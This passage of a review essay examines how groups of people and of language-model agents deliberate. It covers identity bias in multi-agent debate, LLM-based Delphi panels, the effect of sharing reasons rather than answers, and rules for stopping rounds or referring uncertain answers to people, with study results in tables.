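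These are the results for medical exam questions. The rates don't add up to 100% because agents sometimes gave a third answer.

| Model | With labels: adopts peer's / keeps own | Without labels: adopts peer's / keeps own | Bias coefficient (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% / 39% | 39% / 55% | 30.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% / 49% | 41% / 48% | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% / 27% | 50% / 47% | 40.8 |
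| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% / 19% | 51% / 49% | 58.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62% / 38% | 51% / 47% | 20.0 |

The labels made agents lean more towards their peers in 18 of the 20 pairings of five models with four benchmarks. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which had coefficients of −1.5 on medical questions and −14.5 on school mathematics.

Small coefficients are not reliable, however. Without labels, the prompt doesn't identify a copy's own reply, so the difference between adopting and keeping should be zero on average. The measured differences still ranged from −16 to +11 points, probably by chance. Mistral's two negative coefficients could therefore also be due to chance, but Qwen's positive ones are too large for that to be plausible.

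The name "identity bias" may also be too strong, because the two prompts differ in more than the labels. The labelled prompt always puts the peer's reply last and introduces it with "Based on the following other agents' opinions". A model could read this as an instruction to follow the peer. Batra and colleagues used a different prompt and found that models gave more weight to text labelled as their own. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the wording.

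The coefficient rose in the second round of debate, so labels may matter more as a debate continues. Choi and colleagues write that the bias can compound as peers are added. But in their test with Qwen2.5-7B, the coefficient was lower on every benchmark with four disagreeing peers than with one.

### Does removing the labels improve accuracy?

In one of the paper's examples, copies of Llama-3.1-8B had to diagnose a baby with persistent diarrhoea after a bowel infection. One copy correctly chose a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. After reading a peer's reply, it repeated its reasoning, called its original answer correct, and then switched to the peer's answer, fructose intolerance. When the replies were anonymous, it kept the right answer.

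Such cases were common enough to affect the totals. On the medical questions, removing the labels made Qwen2.5-32B 64.3% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one. It also had a smaller drawback, making the model 14.9% less likely to accept a peer's correction.

Overall accuracy nevertheless stayed largely the same for the three models that Choi and colleagues compared. This may be partly because removing labels cannot help on questions where the copies already agree. The theory also predicts no general improvement. A peer that is a copy of the same model is as likely to be right as the agent itself, so giving its reply extra weight does no harm on average. Choi and colleagues prove that the martingale property holds for any fixed weights on an agent's own reply and its peers' replies, provided all agents start with the same belief.

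Following a peer does not always produce agreement. Suppose two agents disagree, read each other's replies and decide independently. If each adopts the other's answer 80% of the time and otherwise keeps its own, they swap answers 64% of the time and agree only 32% of the time. If each instead chooses between the two answers at random, they agree half the time. Removing the labels can therefore reduce bias and still lead agents to agree more often.

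Anonymity would have a clearer drawback if some agents knew more than others. Choi and colleagues removed the labels from copies of Qwen2.5-7B that played different roles. This reduced how often agents adopted a "doctor's" answer from 52% to 35%, and a general "assistant's" answer from 64% to 43%, a drop of about a third in each case. The doctor and the assistant were each right about 80% of the time when they answered alone, so the experiment didn't test the effect of hiding which agent had more expertise.

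### A Delphi panel of language models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) use language models as both the experts and the organiser of a Delphi panel. They want to estimate risks that nobody can measure directly, such as the chance that an attacker with an AI assistant succeeds in building malware.

Five copies of a model play experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate with reasons. Another model, the mediator, summarises the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement, without attributing any view to an expert. The experts then revise their estimates, and the researchers combine the final estimates, usually by taking the mean or median.

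In one test, panels predicted how often an AI agent would succeed on a cybersecurity benchmark, given other agents' results. The paper's headline result is a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 between these predictions and the actual success rates. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Simply predicting the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points.

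For this test, however, the panellists answered only once, and nobody summarised their estimates. The correlations therefore support averaging estimates from several personas, but they are not evidence that further rounds or anonymous feedback help.

Lorenz and Fritz did use two rounds when they repeated three studies of human experts. On the malware questions, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by 5.0 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. This is encouraging, but the questions have no known answers, so we can't tell from the estimates' similarity to those of experts whether the second round made them more accurate.

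The effect on agreement is clearer. In a study of ransomware risks, Lorenz and Fritz measured how much estimates differed before and after the mediator's summary:

| Average difference per task (percentage points) | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas on the same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| The same persona on different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Mediation removed about four fifths of the disagreement between personas but hardly any of the disagreement between models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were on separate panels, so neither received a summary of the other's estimates. Each panel settled on its own answer, and the small change in the second row is not evidence that the models rejected each other's arguments. A user who saw only one panel would have had little warning that another model disagreed.

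Lorenz and Fritz therefore advise users to judge uncertainty from the spread of first-round estimates and the differences between base models, rather than from the spread in the final round. Dalkey's data on convergence support the same advice.

Anonymous feedback also cannot correct a misunderstanding that most panellists share. One ransomware question gave a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000, and asked how AI would change the amount paid. Four of the five panellists on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average across all successful attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. They found the problem by reading the panellists' reasoning, which a summary of the numbers would have left out.

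### Which procedures keep claims alive?

Anonymity is also supposed to protect unpopular ideas. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual claims as five copies of GPT-4o-mini with different personas discussed 40 news cases. One model split each reply into single claims, and another judged which claims matched and which survived from one stage to the next.

The agents used either free discussion or one of four structured procedures: nominal group, Delphi, policy Delphi (which sets out opposing positions instead of seeking one answer), and brainwriting (in which each agent develops one anonymous item before another agent takes over). All four structured procedures hid names, even the nominal group.

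Each structured procedure had two versions. The basic version specified only how information passed between agents. The full version added instructions, for example to protect minority views or give arguments on both sides.

| Procedure | Overlap between agents' claims (0 to 1): full / basic | Distinct claims per stage: full / basic | New claims that survive to the next stage: full / basic |
|---|---|---|---|
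| Free discussion | 0.37 | 13.5 | 68.0% |
| Nominal group | 0.32 / 0.52 | 13.2 / 10.4 | 64.3% / 72.1% |
| Delphi | 0.28 / 0.50 | 14.9 / 10.9 | 63.5% / 70.3% |
| Policy Delphi | 0.24 / 0.49 | 16.5 / 10.6 | 62.0% / 70.8% |
| Brainwriting | 0.17 / 0.30 | 18.2 / 14.3 | 66.8% / 75.3% |

Here a "new" claim is one that goes beyond the original news report. Brainwriting kept the largest number of distinct claims under discussion and, among the structured procedures, had the highest survival rate in both versions. Its agents did not all read the same pooled material, so a claim could continue along one path without competing with all the other agents' claims, but other agents might never see it.

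The extra instructions to protect minority views increased the number of distinct claims in every procedure but lowered their survival rate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that new details displaced older ones because each reply had limited space. Such instructions may therefore help agents raise minority views without helping those views persist in later replies.

The study did not separately track claims held by only a minority or check whether the surviving claims were true. It also cannot isolate the effect of anonymity. The basic Delphi and brainwriting procedures both hid names yet produced very different amounts of overlap, so who receives which information seems to matter at least as much as whether names are attached.

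### Showing reliability without names

Suppose three agents independently answer a question with two options. One is right 90% of the time, and the other two are each right 60% of the time. An equal vote is right 79.2% of the time, while following the strongest agent is right 90% of the time. If hiding the agents' names also hides their track records, the group can't tell which agent is strongest, and voting equally loses almost eleven percentage points of accuracy.

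Names can be very informative. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld information about both the benchmark and the AI agents whose success rates the panels had to predict, the correlation on one benchmark fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Most of the drop came from hiding the agents' identities. Those agents were being assessed and were not panellists, but a panellist's identity can also be informative if it indicates past performance.

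Anonymity also reduces accountability. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting consensus studies, notes that nobody has to answer for an individual anonymous vote. In one arrangement it describes, an administrator knows who the panellists are but they don't know one another's identities, which avoids part of this problem.

The same arrangement could still show track records. The administrator could test each participant on questions with known answers, then attach the score to their replies without a name, job title or "own reply" label. Participants would see that a reply came from someone who was right on 80% of similar questions, but not whether it came from a professor or from themselves. Batra and colleagues found that models respond more to a stated track record than to rank, which suggests that models would use such scores.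 None of the experiments above compared this design with full anonymity.

Measured scores can mislead if the test is short. If one participant is right 70% of the time and another 60%, the weaker one will score at least as well on a 20-question test about three times in ten. Displaying the scores could then give the weaker participant extra influence.

The administrator could instead keep the scores private and use them only to weight the final answers. Roger Cooke's method for combining expert judgments, which Lorenz and Fritz discuss, includes this kind of weighting. Keeping the scores private lets participants judge the arguments for themselves, and weighting the answers doesn't require them to follow the best member, which Pappu and colleagues' teams failed to do even when they knew who it was.

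## Does sharing reasons help more than sharing answers?

Experiments give limited support to the idea that sharing reasons helps more than sharing answers alone. Reasons ought to help more because they can show which answer is right, not just which one the majority favors. Studies of people have had mixed results on whether sharing reasons adds anything to sharing numbers. When copies of GPT-4o read one another's reasoning, they became more likely to adopt both right and wrong answers, by almost the same amount.

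### The case for reasons

A panel improves only if its less accurate members change their answers more than its more accurate members do. Bolger and Wright therefore argue that panellists need a better clue to the truth than one another's confidence or agreement. They recommend asking panellists for detailed reasoning and using that as the feedback.

An experiment by Hao and colleagues shows that sharing answers without reasons does little to help a correct minority persuade others. The researchers took 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and did not correct when it reconsidered them alone. They then showed it the scripted choices of four other participants, without reasons. When one of the four was right and the other three agreed on a wrong answer, GPT-4o switched to the right answer 14.0% of the time, compared with 5.6% when none was right. It switched 61.2% of the time when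 two were right and 89.2% when three were.

Sharing reasons could help a lone right agent persuade the others, but it could also help a lone wrong one. In the earlier example, three agents are each right 60% of the time. If they share only answers and a lone agent, right or wrong, persuades the other two in 10% of splits, the group is right 63.4% of the time. If sharing reasons raises that rate to 40% for lone right agents but leaves it at 10% for lone wrong ones, the group is right 72.0% of the time. If it raises both rates to 40%, the group's accuracy falls to 59.0%.

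### Reasons, numbers or a second try?

Rowe and Wright compared different kinds of feedback in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996). People forecast economic and political events and then revised their forecasts, with or without feedback from others. Accuracy rose in all three conditions, including the control without feedback. Rowe and Wright thought that different processes produced these similar results. Still, because forecasts also improved without feedback, the improvement is weak evidence that any particular kind of feedback helps.

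In their 2005 experiment, *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, Rowe, Wright and McColl found that either statistics or arguments improved accuracy. This supports feedback in general but doesn't show that reasons help more than numbers. The direct comparisons conflict. Best (1974) found that a Delphi group was more accurate with statistics and reasons than with statistics alone, but Dalkey found that a panel that read reasons did no better than one that saw only numbers.

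In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron asked students to estimate 16 quantities, such as the height of the tallest building, twice. Some students worked alone, while others chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten before making a second private estimate. Those who chatted improved on 12 of the 16 questions, while those who worked alone did not improve significantly on any. For example, when students estimated the length of the world's longest music video, the median error fell from 25 minutes to 15 after a chat, but only from 28 to about 27 without one.

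The chat page also displayed everyone's first estimate and confidence, so reasons may not have caused the improvement. In the researchers' own model, which does not depend on reasons, each person moves towards the group's median, and moves further the fewer of the others they expect to beat. In a group of ten, someone who expects to beat four people gives 40% of the weight to their own estimate and 60% to the median. This would often improve their estimate even if nobody had explained their reasoning.

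### Can people tell good reasons from bad?

*Some influences upon revisions of judgment* (McColl, 2010) reports six studies of how people use advice. In the first, staff at Durham University estimated the dates of three events, such as the opening of Japan's first railway. They could then open eight boxes of advice. Four contained only a date, and the other four added a reason, such as an analogy or an appeal to authority. Participants overwhelmingly preferred advice with reasons, although the dates in those boxes ranged from exactly right to wrong by 37 years.

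People liked the reasons, but in the second study they gave the same weight to advice with or without them. The weight is how far a person moves toward the advice, as a share of the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who guesses 1900, reads advice of 1880 and changes to 1894 has moved 6 of the 20 years, a weight of 0.3.

If the person and the adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight for the adviser's answer is 0.5, which halves the expected squared error. A weight of 0.3 still reduces it by 42%, so slightly underweighting one adviser makes little difference. Underweighting matters much more with nine such advisers. The best weight for their average is 0.9, which would reduce the error by 90%, while a weight of 0.3 reduces it by only half.

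Bolger and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Von Swol and Sniezek in which people accepted advice much more readily if it came with reasons, especially written ones. But this improves accuracy only if people accept the right advice, and McColl's later studies give little reason to expect that. Participants who received a step-by-step calculation did not improve their estimates, even when earlier research had shown that the calculation worked. When estimating very large quantities, they moved towards the advice regardless of its quality. In the last study, on infant mortality in ten countries, they could not reliably tell useful advice from useless advice.

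### Panels made from recorded answers

Bolger and colleagues' forecasting experiment, described earlier, tested the effect of sharing reasons on a larger scale. Its 252 participants seldom changed their answers after reading reasons from a panel that mostly disagreed with them, and the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

The panel was simulated. Members of a live panel influence one another, so researchers have to treat the whole panel as a single observation, and Bolger and colleagues calculated that an ordinary comparison of two panel sizes therefore needs 840 people. In their "simulated group response paradigm", researchers collect answers and reasons in advance and show them to new participants one at a time. Each participant then counts as a separate observation, so the same comparison needs 120 people, plus perhaps 60 to supply the recorded answers.

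For the participant, the procedure is the same as a two-round Delphi study. The researchers also control what everyone reads, which let them put every participant in the minority. But participants cannot reply to an objection or ask what a panellist meant, so the design tests a single exchange of reasons rather than a conversation.

Bolger and colleagues varied how many answers participants read, from 6 to 18, and how many different arguments supported each side. In half of the conditions, everyone on the same side gave the same argument in different words, and in the other half, each side gave three different arguments. Reading more varied arguments did not lead participants to change more answers overall, and neither the variety of arguments nor the number of answers significantly affected accuracy.

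Having too much to read is an unlikely explanation. Belton, Wright and colleagues used the same design in *Delphi with feedback of rationales* and asked participants to rate their workload. The median rating was 53 out of 100, similar to ratings for ordinary computer work, and ratings did not rise significantly with panel size.

The content of the reasons offers a better explanation. One question, written in 2018, was whether China and the United States would resume talks to calm their trade war. According to Belton and colleagues, a typical argument for "yes" was that both countries were losing money and needed to find common ground. A typical argument for "no" was that economic pressure at home would push Donald Trump to protect American jobs. Both arguments are plausible, but neither contains a fact that would settle the question.

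Forecasts may also be an unusually hard test, because an unlikely event can happen despite the best arguments against it. On one of the ten questions, harmful changes substantially outnumbered helpful ones. Bolger and colleagues suggest that reasons may be more closely related to the truth in other tasks, such as estimating a value from partial information. They also note that people in real Delphi surveys tend to change their opinions much more than the participants in this study did.

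### What reasons add for language models

The main experiment by Hao and colleagues separates the effect of sharing reasons from the effect of sharing answers. In separate tests, each copy of GPT-4o reconsidered disputed exam questions alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing those answers with full reasoning.

| | Average copy right, disputed questions | Group vote right, all questions | Tokens per question |
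|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Reflecting alone | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Seeing answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasons | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

Sharing reasons made the average copy 1.4 percentage points more accurate than sharing answers alone, but it improved the vote's accuracy by only 0.2 points. It also used 55% more tokens.

In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer when it reflected alone and when it saw only the other copies' answers, but adopted another copy's answer after reading the reasoning behind it. The switch corrected a mistake in 146 cases, replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 166, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 175. Reading reasons therefore did slightly more harm than good in these cases. The overall gain came from copies that also changed their answer in at least one of the other conditions.

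The next table shows how often copies switched answers, by how many of the other four had given the same first answer. It includes only copies that kept their answer when reflecting alone. Every wrong copy had at least one right answer available to it.

| Others with the same answer | Right copy adopts a wrong answer: answers only / with reasons | Wrong copy adopts the right answer: answers only / with reasons |
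|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% / 96% | 60% / 76% |
| 1 | 42% / 61% | 48% / 73% |
| 2 | 22% / 25% | 34% / 44% |
| 3 | 6% / 7% | 19% / 15% |

After Hao and colleagues adjusted for differences in how much support right and wrong copies had, sharing reasons raised harmful switches from 24.4% to 32.1% and helpful ones from 33.1% to 40.4%. The copies followed right answers more often than wrong ones, but they did this equally well without reasons.

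In the bottom row, one copy has the right answer and the other four share a wrong one. Those four accepted the right answer slightly less often when they saw reasons than when they saw only answers, even though reasons should matter most here, where counting answers favours the majority. The difference could be due to chance, but it may also be because each of the four read three arguments for its own wrong answer and only one against it.

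### When a wrong answer comes with a good argument

Hao and colleagues also tested how models respond to arguments of different quality for the same wrong answer. They showed a model a correct answer as its own earlier reply, then a message from one other participant. The message contained the wrong answer alone, a bare claim that this answer was correct, general text that did not solve the problem, or a plausible but false argument written by GPT-5.4.

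| Model adopts the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary debate. The differences within each column are more informative. Compared with a bare claim, empty text made GPT-4o more likely to accept the wrong answer, made DeepSeek's model less likely to accept it, and had little effect on Qwen3-Plus. A plausible false argument misled all three models most often. Evidently, a model can dismiss an empty argument and still be misled by a plausible one. The messages also differed in length, so their quality may not explain the whole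 effect.

This experiment used only wrong answers. To find out whether models respond to soundness or merely to polish, researchers would need to pair both right and wrong answers with strong and weak arguments. A model that can judge soundness should follow a polished argument far more often when the argument's conclusion is right. The distinction matters because, in the tests by Batra and colleagues, a message's reasoning influenced models more than its answer did.

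### Opposite corrections for people and models

People and models can respond very differently to similar feedback. In the forecasting experiment, people had a third of the panel on their side and changed at most about a tenth of their answers. Copies of GPT-4o with one or two of the four others on their side switched in 25–73% of cases after reading reasons. The tasks differed, however, since the people made forecasts and the models answered exam questions they had disagreed about.

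Encouraging people to revise more and models to revise less would be a natural approach. Bolger and Wright suggest that people give others' views more weight when they are more involved and motivated. Guided reflection may also make people more willing to reconsider. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants who reflected on a policy with an AI system's guidance reconsidered their views more than those in two comparison conditions. Views shifted in the same overall direction in all three conditions. Policy views can't be scored against a correct answer, so the experiment could not test whether reconsidering improved them.

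Changing how often participants revise does not help unless it also changes which of them revise. The people in the forecasting experiment would have been no more accurate if they had changed twice as many answers with the same balance of gains and losses. Hao and colleagues found the same problem when they reduced switching. They added an instruction to think independently in the fifth of cases where GPT-4o was most likely to adopt another copy's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

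Their method was good at predicting which copies would switch. It scored a copy that switched higher than one that didn't about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For harmful switches, the figure was only 66%. When the researchers instead used the answer key to select copies that were right and at high risk of switching, the same kind of instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points, but this selection requires already knowing the answer.

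Models also differ in the correction they need. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers on disputed questions when it reflected alone, but only 48% when it saw the others' answers. Seeing those answers made this model more stable, so telling it to ignore the other participants could make it less so.

Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate in varied groups that protect minority views. Members of such groups have more to tell one another, but they still need a way to judge what they read. The most useful reasons may be those that contain something a reader can check. In the experiment by Dalkey and colleagues, a relevant fact improved accuracy without requiring people to decide whose argument sounded best.

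## When should the rounds stop, and how should the answer be taken?

The first exchange usually brings most of the benefit, so a small number of rounds fixed in advance is a sensible default. Dalkey's four-round panels were most accurate in round two, and language models rarely gained much after their first exchange. An organiser can also stop when enough participants agree, when their answers stop changing between rounds, or when a forecast suggests that another round will not help. Stopping at agreement is the riskiest option, because participants can reach agreement by giving in.

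### Why agreement is a poor signal to stop

In the earlier example of three agents that are each right 60% of the time, their first answers are more reliable when unanimous than when split. If the rounds continue until everyone agrees and a lone dissenter always gives in, a user can't tell the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones unless the organiser records how many rounds each took. If a lone agent with the right answer holds out instead, the group never reaches the agreement needed to stop.

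In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir used a simulation to isolate the effect of conformity. Simulated experts gave random ratings on a ten-point scale, then moved towards the average of the nearest cluster of ratings in two further rounds. The researchers varied how far the experts moved, from not at all to all the way. This alone changed the share of pairs in agreement by up to 48 percentage points. Since the first ratings were random, the extra agreement contained no information about the questions.

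Human panellists may also agree just to finish. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, list this among the ways experts can avoid the effort of forming a judgment. They cite an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which panellists were more likely to move towards the group's opinion if over 75% of the panel already agreed. An organiser who reports growing agreement to panellists and stops at 80% may therefore help to produce that agreement.

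### How Delphi studies stop in practice

According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, over 70% of Delphi studies run for a predetermined number of rounds rather than until the panel agrees, and several authors consider three rounds optimal. In Schifano and Niederberger's review of 287 health studies, 66 (23%) stopped once the panel reached consensus, and only 36% clearly defined consensus in advance. Consensus thresholds in the literature range from 51% to 100%, according to *Establishing Internationally Accepted Conceptual and Operational Definitions of Social Prescribing*, so a researcher who chooses one after seeing the ratings can call almost any majority a consensus. Schifano and Niederberger knew of no research on how the stopping rule affects the result.

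In 1979, Dajani, Sincoff and Talley proposed stopping the rounds when answers stop changing. A panel that splits 60 to 40 and stays there has reached a result, and further rounds may only pressure the minority into agreeing. This fits the original purpose of the Delphi method. Von der Gracht (2012), in *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, notes that measuring consensus is an important part of the analysis but not the method's aim.

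A percentage of agreement can also mislead when participants miss a round. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* (Holey, Feeley and colleagues, 2007) reports a three-round Delphi with twelve health students. Agreement with one statement rose from 58% to 70%, then fell to 59%. Two students had missed the second round, and both disagreed with the statement when they returned. A 70% threshold would have stopped the study after the second round, while they were absent.

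Holey and colleagues instead compared each student's ranking of a statement's importance with the same student's ranking in the next round. They used weighted kappa, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are no more similar than chance would produce. Average kappa over eight statements rose from 0.57 between the first two rounds to 0.66 between the last two, although it fell for three statements. The researchers also reworded some statements between rounds to bring the panel closer to consensus, so not all the movement came from students reconsidering.

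### A stability test, worked through

For answers such as "agree" or "disagree", researchers often use McNemar's test, which Kalaian and Kasim (2012), in *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, explain. Let *A* be the number of experts who switch from disagreeing to agreeing, and *D* the number who switch the other way. The test statistic is

(*A* − *D*)² / (*A* + *D*)

A value below 3.84 counts as stable. If switches in both directions were equally likely, a larger value would occur less than about 5% of the time.

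If nine members of a panel of 20 switch to agreeing and one switches to disagreeing, the statistic is 64/10 = 6.4, so the panel should continue. If seven switch each way, the statistic is zero and the panel should stop, even though 14 of its 20 members changed their minds. The test misses individual changes that cancel out because it detects only a shift in the group's total. It also lets small panels stop too easily. If only three members switch, the statistic cannot exceed 3, even if all three move in the same direction.

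Kalaian and Kasim's example of a paired t-test, which compares average ratings, has a similar problem. Ten of eleven imaginary experts changed their rating of an item. The average rose from 2.73 to 3.55 and the ratings spread further apart, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), so Kalaian and Kasim recommend removing the item from the next round. Yet the correlation between the experts' first and second ratings is only 0.04, which means that by another of their tests the answers are about as unstable as they could be.

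Von der Gracht counted 15 types of ways to measure consensus or stability and found mistakes in how researchers applied statistical tests. A simpler check is to report how many panellists changed their answer and by how much.

Some studies combine rules. *Identification of threshold concepts in the undergraduate orthodontics curriculum* describes a panel that needed both 80% agreement and a stable McNemar result after the first round, with a limit of three rounds, so agreement was still a condition of success. *An International Competency Framework for High-Quality Workforce Development in Integrated Care (IC)* describes a study that planned two rounds and would have considered a third only if the group's answers had not been stable, which puts less pressure on dissenters.

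### What if a debate continues after agreement?

Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, tested whether further debate corrects wrong agreements. Their system decides whether a passage of text supports a known answer to a search query. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B start from opposite positions on whether the passage is relevant. In each round, they criticise each other's arguments and each choose a label. The system accepts a label as soon as both copies choose it. If they still disagree after two rounds, the system sends the case to people.

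The researchers took 651 cases in which the copies agreed in round one and continued the debate to round five.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in agreement | 651 | 628 | 626 | 626 | 625 |
| Wrong agreement | 5.0% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The rate of wrong agreement was the same after four extra rounds as at the start. It dipped in round two, but only by about eight cases, which could be due to chance.

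Ban and colleagues conclude that going past two rounds pushes unclear cases towards a wrong "irrelevant" label. In a related test on 700 cases, the system recognised 96.7% of relevant passages with a limit of two rounds and 95.7% with a limit of three. The difference is only about two passages, so the evidence of harm is weak, but there is no sign that the extra round helped.

Stopping at agreement worked fairly well in this system. The copies' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on relevant and irrelevant passages) was 95.2% when they agreed within two rounds, and only 3.5% of cases needed a person. Opposite starting positions may make agreement more informative, because one copy has to abandon its assigned position. A single copy scored only 73.9%, but its prompt forbade explanations while the debaters had to give reasons, so the comparison doesn't show how much the debate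 contributed.

### Acting only when one answer is left

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, developed a method for deciding whether to act on a debate's result or refer the question to a person. They call it conformal social choice, and it has four steps:

1. Three different models debate a multiple-choice question. In each round, every model states a probability for each option.
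2. A program averages the three models' probabilities for each option.
3. The researchers run the same debate on questions with known answers. For each question, they subtract the averaged probability of the right answer from 1, so a high score means that the models gave the right answer little chance. They then set a cut-off that about 95% of these scores do not exceed. With 675 questions, it is the 643rd lowest score.
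4. On a new question, the program scores every option in the same way and keeps those at or below the cut-off. If one option remains, the system gives that answer. If several remain, a person chooses among them. If none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

Suppose the averaged probabilities are 90% for A, 6% for B and 4% for C. In the final round of the mathematics tests, the cut-off was 0.740, so an option needed a probability of at least 26%, and the system would answer A because no other option reached that. In physics the cut-off was 0.973, so 2.7% was enough for an option to qualify, and a person would have to choose among all three.

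If new questions are like the calibration questions, the remaining options include the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. This does not mean that 95% of the system's own answers are right. The guarantee applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as one option remains. In the tests, the remaining options included the right answer 93.0–97.6% of the time, depending on the subject and round.

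The models debated 4,158 exam questions in eight subjects and unanimously settled on a wrong answer to 586. More than one option remained in 81.9% of these cases, so the system would have referred them to a person. It would also have referred 31.9% of the 3,434 correct unanimous answers. People would have had to check about 1,575 unanimous answers to catch 480 mistakes. About 4% of the remaining unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

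The results varied greatly by subject. In law, the conformal method flagged 97.5% of wrong agreements but also 95.9% of right ones, so few agreed answers would escape review. In mathematics, it caught only 4 of 35 wrong agreements. A much simpler rule refers a question if no option has an averaged probability of at least 95%. It did nearly as well overall, flagging 79.4% of wrong agreements and 26.8% of right ones. The main advantages of the conformal method are its guarantee and the short list of options it gives the reviewer.

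The data also support stopping early. The first exchange reduced the average number of remaining options in all eight subjects, but the next two exchanges reduced it further in only four. In law, the probability an option needed to stay on the list fell from 2% before the debate to 0.3% at the end, because by then the models gave some right answers almost no chance. First-round disagreement is often a better warning than the disagreement that remains after a debate, as Lorenz and Fritz also advised.

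Stopping as soon as one option remains can save computation, but the guarantee no longer applies. This would reduce the average debate from twelve model calls to about 5.5 in physics but only to 11.7 in law, where the list rarely shrinks to one option. In physics, the answers given before the final round were right 95.7% of the time, compared with 90.9% when debates stopped at unanimity.

Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed another adaptive rule, which stops a debate when the answers stabilise. Wang and colleagues point out that such a rule can detect agreement but not whether the agreed answer is right. In Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates, for example, nearly all disputed questions ended in unanimity, and many of the unanimous answers were wrong.

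### Is a debate worth starting?

A forecast can save the most computation if it comes before the first exchange. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer a question, argue for an alternative, and state its confidence in each. A small classifier then examined 41 features of the reply, such as hedging words, and started a debate if the answer looked doubtful. The researchers trained the classifier on two datasets and tested the system on six others, three of them with images. These are averages over the six:

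| | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 81.1% | 1,324 |
| Vote over five answers | 82.2% | 7,626 |
| Debate on every question | 84.7% | 5,701 |
| Debate only when stated confidence is low | 82.3% | 1,833 |
| iMAD | 86.4% | 2,053 |

iMAD used 64% fewer tokens than debating every question and was more accurate, because it avoided many debates that would have spoiled a right answer. On school mathematics, debating every question corrected 19.1% of answers and spoiled 14.0%. iMAD debated only 22% of the questions, which corrected 16.2% of all answers and spoiled 2.7%. Stated confidence was a poorer guide, since the model was often highly confident in wrong answers.

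The baselines may make these gains look larger than they are. The single answers were right on only 71.3% of the school mathematics problems, whereas GPT-4o-mini scored 93.6% on the same benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Fan and colleagues' default setting also removes randomness from the model's replies. If they used it for the vote, the five answers would have been nearly identical, so voting could hardly have helped.

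### Voting, consensus or a judge?

The stopping rule also affects how to get a final answer from the group. A group that must agree before it stops ends with one answer, while a group that stops after a fixed number of rounds still needs a vote, a median or a judge to produce one.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with required consensus. Three copies of Llama 3 8B with different expert personas discussed each question. Under the consensus rules, the discussion ended once more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents agreed on a solution, depending on the rule. Under the voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted.

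| Score (%) | One step-by-step answer | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53.1 | 54.0 | 51.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 32.2 | 36.0 | 31.1 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 43.6 | 56.7 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 28.4 | 54.8 |

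Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better than voting on knowledge tasks, by 2.8 points on average, while voting works better on reasoning tasks, by 13.2 points. They suggest that consensus makes agents check one another's facts, while voting lets them explore several lines of reasoning. But the two methods tied on StrategyQA, so voting's lead comes entirely from the murder mysteries and reading comprehension. Even in reading comprehension, consensus did better when the passage did not contain an answer. Whether a task seems to need "reasoning" may therefore be an unreliable guide to choosing a method.

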